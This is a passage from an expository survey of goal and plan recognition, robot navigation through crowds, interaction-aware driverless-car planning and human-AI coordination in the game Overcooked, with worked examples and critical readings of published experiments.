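The following year, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), replaced the yes-or-no rule with probabilities. For each possible goal, the planner now runs twice. It finds the cheapest plan that fits the observations and the cheapest plan that does not. Let Δ be the cost of the second minus the cost of the first, so that Δ is positive if an agent with this goal would have to pay extra to behave differently. (The paper subtracts the other way round, which only changes the sign.)

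Ramírez and Geffner assume that the probability of a course of action falls exponentially with its cost. Fitting the observations then has a weight of exp(−β × cost of the first plan), and not fitting them has a weight of exp(−β × cost of the second). The two probabilities have to add up to one, which gives

P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

The constant β sets how strongly the agent avoids unnecessary cost. If β is zero, the agent ignores cost and the observer learns nothing about its goal from the observations. If β is very large, the agent almost always takes the cheaper option. The observer multiplies each result by the goal's prior probability, then rescales the products so they add up to one.

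For example, suppose an agent starts at (0,0) on an open grid and moves one square at a time, at a cost of 1 per move. It may be heading for (4,0), (0,4) or (4,4), and all three are equally likely at first. Its first move is east. With β = 1, the calculation is:

| Possible goal | Cheapest route starting east | Cheapest route starting another way | Δ | Likelihood | Probability of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
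| (4,0) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| (0,4) | 6 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| (4,4) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The 2009 rule would have kept both (4,0) and (4,4), because a first move east is efficient for either. The new method favours (4,0), because any other first move would waste two moves for an agent going there. If the second move is north, the probability of (4,4) rises to 0.68 and the other two goals get 0.16 each.

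The example also shows a weakness of the method, which compares only the cheapest plan of each kind and doesn't count how many there are. If the agent goes east four times and arrives at (4,0), the method still gives (4,4) a probability of 0.36, even though an agent choosing at random among the 70 shortest routes to (4,4) would start with four moves east only one time in 70. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this weakness and consider the approximation reasonable when cheap plans are much more likely than expensive ones and there are no ties for the cheapest, but an open grid has many such ties.

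The new method can handle imperfect agents. In one example, an agent on a larger grid moves towards one of six goals by a route that is not the shortest to any of them, so the 2009 rule would have rejected all six. The new method at first ranks three wrong goals above the right one, but by the eleventh move it clearly identifies the right one.

Using a planner also makes it easier to recognise when an agent is pursuing two goals at once. The best plan for buying a book and meeting a friend may not be a combination of the best plans for each, so a plan library would need a separate entry for the pair. A planner can treat both as a single goal.

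### The original experiments

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method on six kinds of problem, including spelling words with blocks, delivering packages, and attacking computer servers. They generated a plan for a hidden goal, gave the program between 10% and 100% of the plan's actions, and checked whether the hidden goal was among those the program ranked highest. With an optimal planner and half the actions, the hidden goal was always among them. With a tenth of the actions, the success rate ranged from 75% to 100%, but several goals often tied for first place. In the spelling problems, an average of six of the 20 words tied.

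With 20 possible words, the observer has to run the planner 40 times, and the optimal planner took between 20 and 35 minutes per problem. A greedy planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but with half the actions visible it ranked the true word highest only 54% of the time. For package deliveries with half the actions visible, the greedy planner did as well as the optimal one and took five seconds instead of nearly 14 minutes. The accuracy lost by using the greedy planner therefore depends a great deal on the problem.

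### Faster methods and language models

Later researchers reduced this computation by doing most of the planning in advance. One common approach uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. If a warehouse has only one door to its loading bay, going through that door is a landmark for every goal in the bay. The program finds each goal's landmarks beforehand, then ranks the goals by the fraction of their landmarks that the observed agent has completed.

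In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) compared a landmark program with four language models on four kinds of problem. They gave each model the rules, the starting situation, the possible goals and the observed actions, and asked it to assign a probability to each goal. The table shows how often the true goal was among those ranked highest.

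| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 50% | 100% | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% | 98–134 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% | 15–17 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% | 9–11 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% | about 500–620 |

The scores with 10% of the actions visible overstate how well the language models did, because a recogniser can score well by naming many goals. GPT-OSS named 4.9 goals on average and the landmark program 1.3, and the landmark program was more precise, at 39% against 28%. In the simplest problems, which had only two possible goals, GPT-4o scored 100% with 10% of the actions visible, but it named 1.9 goals on average. With all the actions visible, GPT-OSS was slightly more precise than the landmark program.

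Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how well they combine a growing list of observations. That may be right, but the models also seem to have done very different amounts of reasoning. They had to give the probabilities before the explanation, so that the explanation couldn't influence them. But GPT-OSS produced 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o, so it probably worked through the problem before giving its probabilities. The models also weren't told that there could be gaps between the observed actions, and some treated the gaps as errors. The results are therefore a poor guide to what language models can do at their best, especially as stronger ones have since come out.

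Recognition can also be very fast. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that infers the goals of agents moving over maps from the game StarCraft. The program first plans several routes to each goal and stores a compact numerical summary of each route's shape. It then compares the agent's movements so far with the stored routes. Recognition took 0.03 seconds per problem after about five and a half minutes of preparation. An older method that called a planner after each observation took more than three hours.

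The program's reported accuracy was 86%, but that figure counts each wrong goal the program rejected as a correct classification. Each problem appears to have had seven possible goals, so the program would still classify five of them correctly when it picked the wrong one. It named the true goal about half the time, averaged over early and late stages of the journey. A slower version that allows for differences in speed did slightly better, at 54%, but took 20 seconds.

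Standard benchmarks may also make recognition look easier than it is. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, point out that the usual test problems came from similar planning programs and don't test different ways of reaching the same goal. They generated five plans for each goal and tested the landmark program on all of them. With 10% of the actions visible, its precision was 57% if it had to get at least one of the five plans right, and 13% if it had to get all five right. With every action visible, the figures were 95% and 93%. The drop shows that an observer who sees only a little of a plan may recognise a goal when the agent pursues it one way and miss it when the agent pursues it another way. It doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the choice of planner, because any recogniser that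 is sometimes wrong would do worse on the stricter test.

### What the observer has to assume

In all these tests, the observer is outside the scene and the agent ignores it. In many multi-agent systems, though, the observer is in the scene and the agent reacts to it. Suppose the agent's goal on the grid is (4,0), but a robot trying to infer that goal is standing at (1,0), so the agent steps north to let it pass. If the robot leaves itself out of the calculation, it gives the agent's true goal a probability of 0.08 and (0,4) a probability of 0.59. The robot could include itself in the planning problem, but then it would have to work out what the agent expects it to do, which leads back to the nested models of the interactive POMDP.

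Being present has the advantage of letting the observer act to find out more, as the active goal recognition program did in its grid world. For example, the robot could move to a spot where agents with different goals would have to pass it on different sides.

The observer also needs a list of possible goals. The probabilities of the listed goals always add up to one, so if the agent is going to (4,−4) and that goal isn't on the list, a first move east still gives (4,0) a probability of 0.59. The scheduler in Craft World handled a missing goal because a similar one was on its list, but an observer's list won't always include a similar goal.

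A goal recognition program also needs a record of what the agent is doing. Albrecht and Stone note that in areas such as robot soccer, observers can't see actions directly and have to infer them from sensor readings or changes in the surroundings. Researchers treat this as a separate problem, called activity recognition, and most goal recognition programs start with a list of actions that is already correct, if incomplete.

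Most of these methods assume that the agent and the observer understand the world in the same way. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2011) extends the pair's earlier approach to agents with incomplete information and uncertain actions, but the observer still shares the agent's model of everything except its goal. If an agent goes to the library because it wrongly believes that the library is open, an observer who knows that it is closed may conclude that the agent wants something else.

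Finally, the formula treats extra moves as a mistake, but an agent may make them on purpose. If the agent wants to reach (0,4) and can spare two moves, it can start by going east, and the observer will give its true goal a probability of only 0.08. If the observer assumes a more rational agent, with β = 3, the same detour reduces the probability to 0.002.

### Working out who is on which team

When several agents act at once, the observer may have to infer their teams as well as their goals. Thomas and colleagues give the example of two drones flying towards neighbouring buildings. The drones may be surveying the area together, attacking together or on unrelated errands. With three drones and four possible goals, there are 116 ways to divide the drones into teams and give each team a goal. With ten drones and the same four goals, there are about 305 million.

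Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle (2010), in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, proved that recognising the plans of multiple agents is NP-complete even if the plan library lists every plan in full. With one agent and such a library, a program can solve the problem in polynomial time. The number of possible teams therefore makes the problem hard even without nested plans.

*New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2011) gives polynomial-time methods for some easier cases, in which teams never change and either no team has more than two members or the links between agents form a simple pattern such as a star or a line. If teams can change, the problem is NP-complete even when the agents are linked in a line. It is also NP-complete for a single agent that switches back and forth between activities, as the agents in the scheduling experiments did.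 *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (2015), by the same researchers, proves that even the one-step version of the problem is NP-complete if the number of agents isn't fixed.

These results are about the worst case, which programs can often avoid. *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)* (2016) describes a program that rules out unlikely combinations as it goes. In tests with teams stacking blocks, it needed an average of 1.05 new plans per goal at each time step, compared with 0.56 for a single agent. Thomas and colleagues' program had to construct only ten complete explanations at the last step of its test. But because it scores each team separately, it can't account for one team trying to block another.

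*Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents* (Zhang, Zeng and Chen, 2022) groups agents by the landmarks they seem to be heading for. This is useful for finding agents that could work together, but less reliable for finding those that already do, because two rivals racing for the same charging point would end up in the same group.

### Whether behaviour can identify a goal

Ramírez and Geffner's formula requires the observer to decide beforehand how rational the agent is. It would be better to learn the agent's rationality and goal together from its behaviour, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't determine both. They describe an agent as a combination of a reward function, which specifies what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, which many different combinations could produce.

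Suppose an agent always takes the shortest route to (4,0). It may want to be there and plan well. It may want to be anywhere else but plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what it should. Or it may want nothing, and have a planner that produces this route whatever the reward. The formula has the same ambiguity because it depends only on the product of β and Δ. If the agent likes cost instead of disliking it, and reliably chooses what it likes least, β and Δ both change sign and every probability stays the same.

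Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity is not enough to pick out the sensible explanation from the strange ones. Given any description of the agent's behaviour, a few extra lines of code turn it into one of the strange combinations, so these are never much more complicated than the simplest explanation that fits. A realistic account of a person, including their biases and mistakes, could easily be longer than the strange ones.

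This matters much less for an observer that only needs to predict the agent. All the explanations lead to the same walk, so a robot trying to avoid a collision can use any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even for an observer that already knows what the agent would do in every situation and so has nothing left to predict.

Real observers have seen the agent in only a few situations, and explanations that fit what they saw may predict different behaviour in other situations. As with Ruth and the roadworks, a blocked route would distinguish an agent that wants to reach (4,0) from one that just repeats a fixed series of moves. No test can distinguish the competent agent from the one that wants the opposite and always fails, because they behave identically in every situation.

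The difference between those two matters if the observer wants to help. Carrying the agent to (4,0) would give the first what it wants and the second what it most wants to avoid. In practice, people and programs assume that agents are reasonably good at pursuing their goals. The designers can confirm this for a warehouse robot from its specification, but an observer watching a stranger has to rely on what it knows about similar agents.

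## Robots that freeze in a crowd

In the grid example above, a robot misread another agent's detour because it didn't account for standing in that agent's way. A robot that overlooks its effect on a whole crowd may be unable to move at all. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complicated enough, the robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a long detour, even though there is usually a way through.

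### Why better forecasts are not enough

Many robots first predict where each pedestrian will go, then look for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. The simplest prediction is that people will keep walking at their current velocity, but small errors grow quickly. If the robot's estimate of someone's speed could be off by 0.3 metres per second in either direction, that person could be anywhere along a 0.6-metre stretch of floor after one second and a 3-metre stretch after five. In a crowd, these stretches soon overlap and leave no gap.

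The obvious remedy is to predict each person more accurately, and several research groups tried this. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that even perfect predictions would not solve the problem. Suppose the robot knows the exact path that each of n pedestrians will take. The cost of a path f for the robot is then

J(f) = c(f, z₁, …, zₙ)

where z₁ to zₙ are the pedestrians' paths, and c is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. The robot can change only f. Each extra pedestrian takes up more of the same floor, so the lowest possible cost goes up as the crowd grows, until no free path remains. Uncertain predictions take up even more floor than exact ones, so they can only make this worse.

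Even a few people can block the robot's way. If they walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, a perfect forecast of their paths shows no gap between them, so the robot goes round them even if they would gladly let it through.

Such a forecast is perfect only while the robot keeps out of the way, because people would change their paths if it moved forward. Trautman argues that people get through crowds by each adapting a little to the others. In a recording he analysed, people walking side by side moved apart when they saw someone coming the other way. A planner that treats their paths as fixed can't find the gap between them, because it opens only when someone heads for it. The robot therefore needs to predict how people will respond to it as well as where they are going.

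### Predicting the robot as part of the crowd

Trautman considered two ways to include this response. One was to assume that everyone gives way to whatever path the robot chooses. He rejected this because a robot that assumes it can control the crowd would be "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. The other was to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict everybody's path together. He and Krause did this with a method called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, and here each curve is a path that someone might take.

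The method repeats the following steps:

1. For the robot and each pedestrian separately, it fits a Gaussian process to the positions observed so far and a likely destination.
2. It draws one path at random for each of them. Together, these paths make up one possible future for the whole crowd.
3. It gives this future a weight, which is the product of 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²) over every pair and every moment. Here d is the distance between the two, h is a safety distance based on how closely real pedestrians pass each other, and α sets how strongly the method penalises closeness.
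4. It draws many such futures and uses their weights to estimate the most probable one. The robot then takes the first step of its own path in that future.
5. It observes everyone's new positions and starts again.

With α = 0.99, two people in the same spot contribute a factor of 0.01, two people at distance h contribute 0.40, and two people at distance 3h contribute 0.99. Futures with near-collisions therefore get almost no weight.

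A simplified example shows why this leads to cooperation. A robot and a pedestrian are heading straight for each other and need to shift 1 metre apart to pass. Suppose the relative probability of either one shifting sideways by x metres is exp(−x²/2). If one of them moves the whole metre, that future has a relative probability of 0.61. If each moves half a metre, it is 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.78. The most probable future is therefore an equal split, so the robot moves half a metre and expects the pedestrian to do the same.

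If the pedestrian keeps coming straight on, the new observations gradually outweigh the assumption of cooperation, and the robot goes round.

### Recorded crowds and a lunchtime cafeteria

Trautman first tested the method on a video of people outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, the planner had the same start and destination as a real pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. The pedestrians' paths averaged 378 pixels and the joint planner's averaged 370. A noncooperative planner, which expected no response from the crowd, averaged 403 pixels and took a longer path than the pedestrian in nine of the ten runs. Despite its detours, it came within a shoulder's width of someone in two runs, compared with one for the joint planner.

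The people in the video could not react to a simulated robot. They had already made room for the real pedestrian, so the test showed only that the joint planner could anticipate those openings.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, reports a live test in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. They also published the test in a journal in 2015. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd. The density reached about one person per square metre, with diners standing almost shoulder to shoulder. People barely noticed the robot at first, so the researchers enlarged it to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat.

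They also modelled several possible goals for each person. From earlier recordings, they worked out where diners tended to linger, such as the pizza counter and the soda fountain, and how often diners went from one of these places to another. The planner then gave more weight to destinations that fitted a person's movements so far, as in goal recognition.

An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted these runs as unsafe. The last two columns of the table group their counts by crowd density, in people per square metre.

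| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe below about 0.55 | Unsafe at about 0.55 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several possible goals, no response | 126 | 63% | 43% | 88% |
| One goal per person, with response | 89 | 28% | 11% | 75% |
| Several possible goals, with response | 108 | 19% | 11% | 52% |

The noncooperative planner had the better model of where people were going, but it was unsafe more than twice as often as the cooperative planner, which had a simpler model of their goals and assumed they would respond. Adding several goals to the cooperative planner made no difference in the thinner crowds. It seems to have helped in the denser ones, although those figures come from only 24 and 21 runs.

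The overall rates exaggerate the benefit of cooperation because 46% of the noncooperative planner's runs were in the denser crowds, compared with only 19% of the best planner's. With the same mix of densities, the best planner would have been unsafe in roughly 30% of runs, which is about half the noncooperative planner's rate rather than the third that the overall rates imply. All three planners usually failed above 0.8 people per square metre.

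Six people also drove the robot by remote control for a total of 85 runs and never needed an emergency stop. Trautman and colleagues describe their best planner as comparable to these operators, which is true only of its travel time. The humans did much better on safety, although the study treated human control as safe by definition.

A fifth method, a reactive planner, headed straight for the goal at the highest speed it calculated to be safe. It never collided, but it stopped moving forward when the density rose above 0.55. The noncooperative planner more often tried to move along the walls, but the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them.

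One limitation is that the operator walked within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the crowd. People also responded in ways the model did not cover. When the robot turned on the spot to look for an opening, one diner kept stepping round to stay in front of it.

### Cars that expect other drivers to react

Driverless cars have a similar problem. According to Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, cars that treat people as obstacles to avoid may never manage to merge onto a highway, or may get stuck at a four-way stop. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a planner that predicts how a human driver will react to each thing the car might do. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

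- the driver's response to a plan u: h*(u) = the action h that maximises R_driver(u, h)
- the car's choice: the plan u that maximises R_car(u, h*(u))

R_driver is the driver's reward function, which favours outcomes such as making progress and avoiding collisions. The researchers estimated it from human driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from what they do. The planner assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as given and chooses the best response to it, which avoids an endless regress in which each models the other.

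This planner may merge in front of another car and expect the driver to brake, where a conventional planner would merge behind. At an intersection, it may back up slightly to get a hesitant driver to go first. Nobody programmed these moves as signals. In a driving simulator, the car earned a significantly higher reward with this planner than with one that treated the driver as an obstacle. That reward was the car's own, so the result doesn't show that the human drivers were better off.

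The planner also depends on the driver noticing the car. Suppose that merging ahead is worth 5 points to the car and a collision costs 1,000. If the driver fails to brake with probability q, merging is worthwhile only if

5 × (1 − q) > 1,000 × q

which means that q must be below about 0.5%, or one driver in 200. A car that knows exactly where the driver wants to go still doesn't know whether the driver is looking at a phone. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues let the car find out by testing the driver. For example, it can inch forward at an intersection and see whether the driver reacts before it commits itself.

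Driverless cars on public roads have also wrongly predicted what another driver intended. On 3 June 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another vehicle was approaching at about 40 miles per hour in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed with the US road safety regulator, the car's software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, into the car's path. The car braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other vehicle left the turning lane, went straight on and struck the car's right rear side. McFarland, in *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash*, reported minor injuries to passengers.

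The police found the other driver most at fault. It was reasonable to predict that the driver would turn right, since most drivers in a right-turn lane probably do, but the prediction was wrong, and by stopping, the Cruise car stayed in the other vehicle's path. Cruise recalled the software in 80 vehicles and stated that an updated version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. The company had recorded one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns.

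### When people do not make way

A planner that assumes people will cooperate can be pushy as well as unsafe. Robot A in the warehouse could safely keep to the left aisle if B always gave way, but people in a corridor have not agreed to do so. Even a robot that plans to share the detour equally requires people to adjust to a machine. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that treating other drivers as moving obstacles is "physically safe", even if it makes a car defensive. For a hospital robot that can arrive a minute late without causing problems, waiting may well be the right policy.

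*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that people will cooperate with a robot, in a study of 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of participants built towers by carrying blocks between tables in a small workspace while a robot moved among them. The robot used five methods in turn, from ignoring people to planning jointly with them. The joint planner did no better than simpler methods, because participants often did not cooperate with the robot in return. When the robot was more efficient, people were often less comfortable and got less done.

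This study seriously challenges the cafeteria result because it also involved real people. However, its participants had a task to finish in a cramped room, and its joint planner differed from Trautman's. The study also found that the standard measure of prediction error, the average distance between predicted and actual positions, did not reliably indicate how well a robot would navigate. That fits Trautman's argument that more accurate forecasts of individual paths are not enough.

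Recent simulations show how much a robot's performance depends on whether pedestrians react to it. The planner in *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025) improved success rates mainly when pedestrians were uncooperative. When they made way, its route planning had little advantage over a standard method. *HiCrowd* (2026) compares several planners, and its own, which has the robot join streams of pedestrians, froze least often in every setting. In the same comparison, planners trained by reinforcement learning collided more often when the simulated pedestrians replayed recorded paths and could not react, probably because these planners had learned to rely on people moving aside.

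Two other new systems fail in opposite ways. The planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) predicts where people will be and had no collisions in 300 trials, but it ran out of time more often as the crowd grew denser, from 7% of trials to 59%. The paper distinguishes this from the original freezing problem because free paths still existed and the planner was too cautious to take them. It suggests that changing the penalties would help. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a learned planner that reached its goal in 88% of trials among 30 pedestrians who never gave way, and collided in the other 12%.

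The simulated crowds were different, so these figures don't show which planner is better. *TASC* (2026) calls timeouts the standard proxy for freezing, but a timeout rate means little without the collision rate, since a robot can avoid timeouts by pushing through the crowd. A fair comparison would also need to test every robot among the same pedestrians, with the same willingness to make way.

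## Cooking with an unfamiliar partner

The two players in the video game Overcooked share a goal, unlike the diners in the cafeteria, who each had their own destination. Both players want to serve as many dishes as possible, but each still has to work out which part of the job the other is doing. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the game to test how well artificial agents work with people. A cook puts three onions in a pot, lets the soup cook for 20 time steps, puts it in a dish and takes it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points, whoever did the work.

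They used five kitchens:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate area, one better placed for filling pots and the other for serving.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, where the cooks block each other unless they go round in the same direction.
- Forced Coordination has the ingredients and dishes on one side and the pots and serving counter on the other, so neither cook can serve a soup alone.
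- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter, and passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them round.

### Agents that expect a copy of themselves

Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why it works less well for cooperation. In a competitive game, an agent that expects perfect play chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent chooses the move that would earn the pair 8 points if its partner replied perfectly, but they get only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

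Self-play also gives an agent less varied experience in a cooperative game than in a competitive one. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) that competing agents keep learning to exploit each other, so each keeps facing new strategies. But once two cooperating copies find a routine that works, neither gains by changing its own part, and they stop exploring alternatives.

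The agents that Carroll and colleagues trained this way did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a simulated human. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot. If the human filled the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for a soup from the top. In Coordination Ring, the agents expected their partner to move in a particular direction at each stage of the task, and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. People who played with these agents had to do most of the adapting.

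### Copying people's actions

To give an agent a more realistic partner, Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each kitchen and trained a neural network to imitate the players. Given a description of the kitchen, the network outputs a probability for each of six actions. It models people's policy, so it may learn that someone holding an onion usually walks towards a pot, but nothing in its design represents a goal such as making soup. The network sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into its partner, so the researchers made it act at random after three steps in the same place.

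They then trained an agent with this imitation human as its partner. In a trial with 60 people, each participant played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation human scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant, but the researchers had excluded 41 games in which the participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When they included those games, the lead over ordinary self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06).

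Even a clear lead would not have shown that the agent had learned about people. A partner that sometimes acts at random creates many unusual situations, and the agent may have improved only because it had practised in more of them. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but suggested testing it.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately in self-play and then paired them with each other, which researchers call cross-play. They also trained a second set of agents that started each game from a situation recorded when separately trained agents had played together. Each of these still trained only with copies of itself. The table gives the agents' average scores.

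| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with a copy | With another agent | Varied starts: with a copy | With another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts removed most of the loss from an unfamiliar partner in Forced Coordination and more than half of it in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, a gap of 71 points remained. Much of the loss therefore came from agents not knowing what to do in an unfamiliar situation, rather than from misjudging the partner's intentions. An agent can make good use of a plate left on an odd counter without knowing why it is there. The test used only programs as partners, so it doesn't show how much of the loss with human partners has the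 same cause.

### Practising with many partners

Another way to prepare an agent for strangers is to train it with a wide variety of partners. Carroll and colleagues had tried a population of three agents that trained with each other, but it had much the same problems as self-play, because agents that train together tend to end up playing alike. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, kept the partners apart. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works as follows:

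1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each separately and from a different random start, so that they can develop different habits.
2. Save three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. This gives 96 partners, from novices to experts.
3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent to score as highly as possible with all of them.

The designers don't give the new agent its partners' intentions or a component for inferring them. Because the partners are frozen, the agent has to learn to adapt to them.

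Training with novices as well as fully trained partners greatly improved the agent's results. When its partner was a model that imitated human play, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with agents trained by several methods. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model that imitated human players. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all the others, although the preference over the agent trained with the human model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me",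 while others got stuck. In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

This is good evidence that varied practice works better than self-play, but weaker evidence that it works better than a model that imitates people, because Strouse and colleagues trained that model on about a third as much data per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues did.

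Later tests showed that the agent's training partners limit what it can do. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with partners that did only half the job. When a partner plated and served soup but never fetched an onion, a self-play agent put no onions in the pot, so there was nothing to serve. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play also kept to plating and did little when the partner was already doing it. An agent trained with a more varied population put about five onions in the pot per game.

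A partner may also want something different from the agent. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, and a human who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which produced worthless mixed soups. It had trained only with partners that pursued the highest score. The paper proposes adding partners with various hidden preferences to the training population. According to the project page, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans*, 60 volunteers consistently preferred the resulting agent when free to play as they liked.

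### Inferring which job the other cook is doing

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents a cook that reasons about its partner's intentions and needs no training with partners. In the paper's version of the game, the cooks chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and serve them. Every cook knows the recipe and its subtasks, such as taking the lettuce to the knife, and can see the whole kitchen. The cooks can't communicate, so each has to infer which subtasks the others have taken on.

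The method, Bayesian delegation, keeps a probability for every possible division of the work, including those in which two cooks share a subtask. It starts by ruling out subtasks that nobody can do yet and favouring those that would take less time. After each move, it updates the probabilities:

P(division | moves so far) ∝ P(division) × P(each move | division)

As in goal recognition by planning, a planner calculates the value of each move for each subtask. The probability that a cook makes a move is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the move's value for the subtask assigned to that cook, and β again sets how reliably the cook chooses good moves.

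For example, suppose cooks A and B have a tomato and a lettuce to chop. B can step left, towards the lettuce, or right, towards the tomato, and a step the wrong way adds two steps in total. With β = 1, B steps left with probability 0.88 if it is working on the lettuce and 0.12 if it is working on the tomato. A starts with the probabilities in the second column below, then sees B step left. For the first row, 0.30 × 0.88 = 0.264. The four products add up to 0.5, so dividing by 0.5 gives 0.53.

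| Division of work | At first | After B steps left | After A steps right and B steps left again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tomato, B lettuce | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| A lettuce, B tomato | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Both tomato | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Both lettuce | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

At first, A had no reason to prefer either vegetable. After B's first step, A picks the most probable division and goes for the tomato. The last column assumes that A's choice is as informative as B's step. A counts its own step as evidence because it reasons from what everyone can see, which helps the two cooks settle on the same division. If "both lettuce" had been the most probable, A would have planned both cooks' moves together and carried out its own, such as taking the lettuce from B across a counter.

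Wang and colleagues compared this method with four simpler ones in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with a limit of 100 steps. The "fixed beliefs" cook starts with the same probabilities as in the full method but never updates them. The "uniform" cook updates its probabilities but starts with all divisions of the work equally likely. The "divide and conquer" cook also makes inferences but assumes that cooks never share a subtask. The "greedy" cook takes whichever subtask it can finish soonest and ignores what the others are doing. All the cooks in a team used the same method.

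| Method | Steps, two cooks | Subtasks completed, two cooks | Steps, three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 34.5 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 41.3 |
| Uniform | 50.4 | 94% | 56.8 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 61% | 67.2 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 57% | 75.9 |

The greedy cook took twice as long as Bayesian delegation, but this difference exaggerates the value of inferring intentions, because divide and conquer also makes inferences and was just as slow with two cooks. Neither the greedy cook nor divide and conquer can plan a shared subtask, and both failed in a kitchen where the cooks have to pass food across a counter that separates them.

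Comparing Bayesian delegation with fixed beliefs isolates the effect of learning from the other cooks' moves. With two cooks, learning saved only 2.3 steps, which could be chance given the margins of error, but with three it saved 6.8. A sensible first guess about who will do what is therefore nearly enough for two cooks, and watching the others becomes more useful as the team grows.

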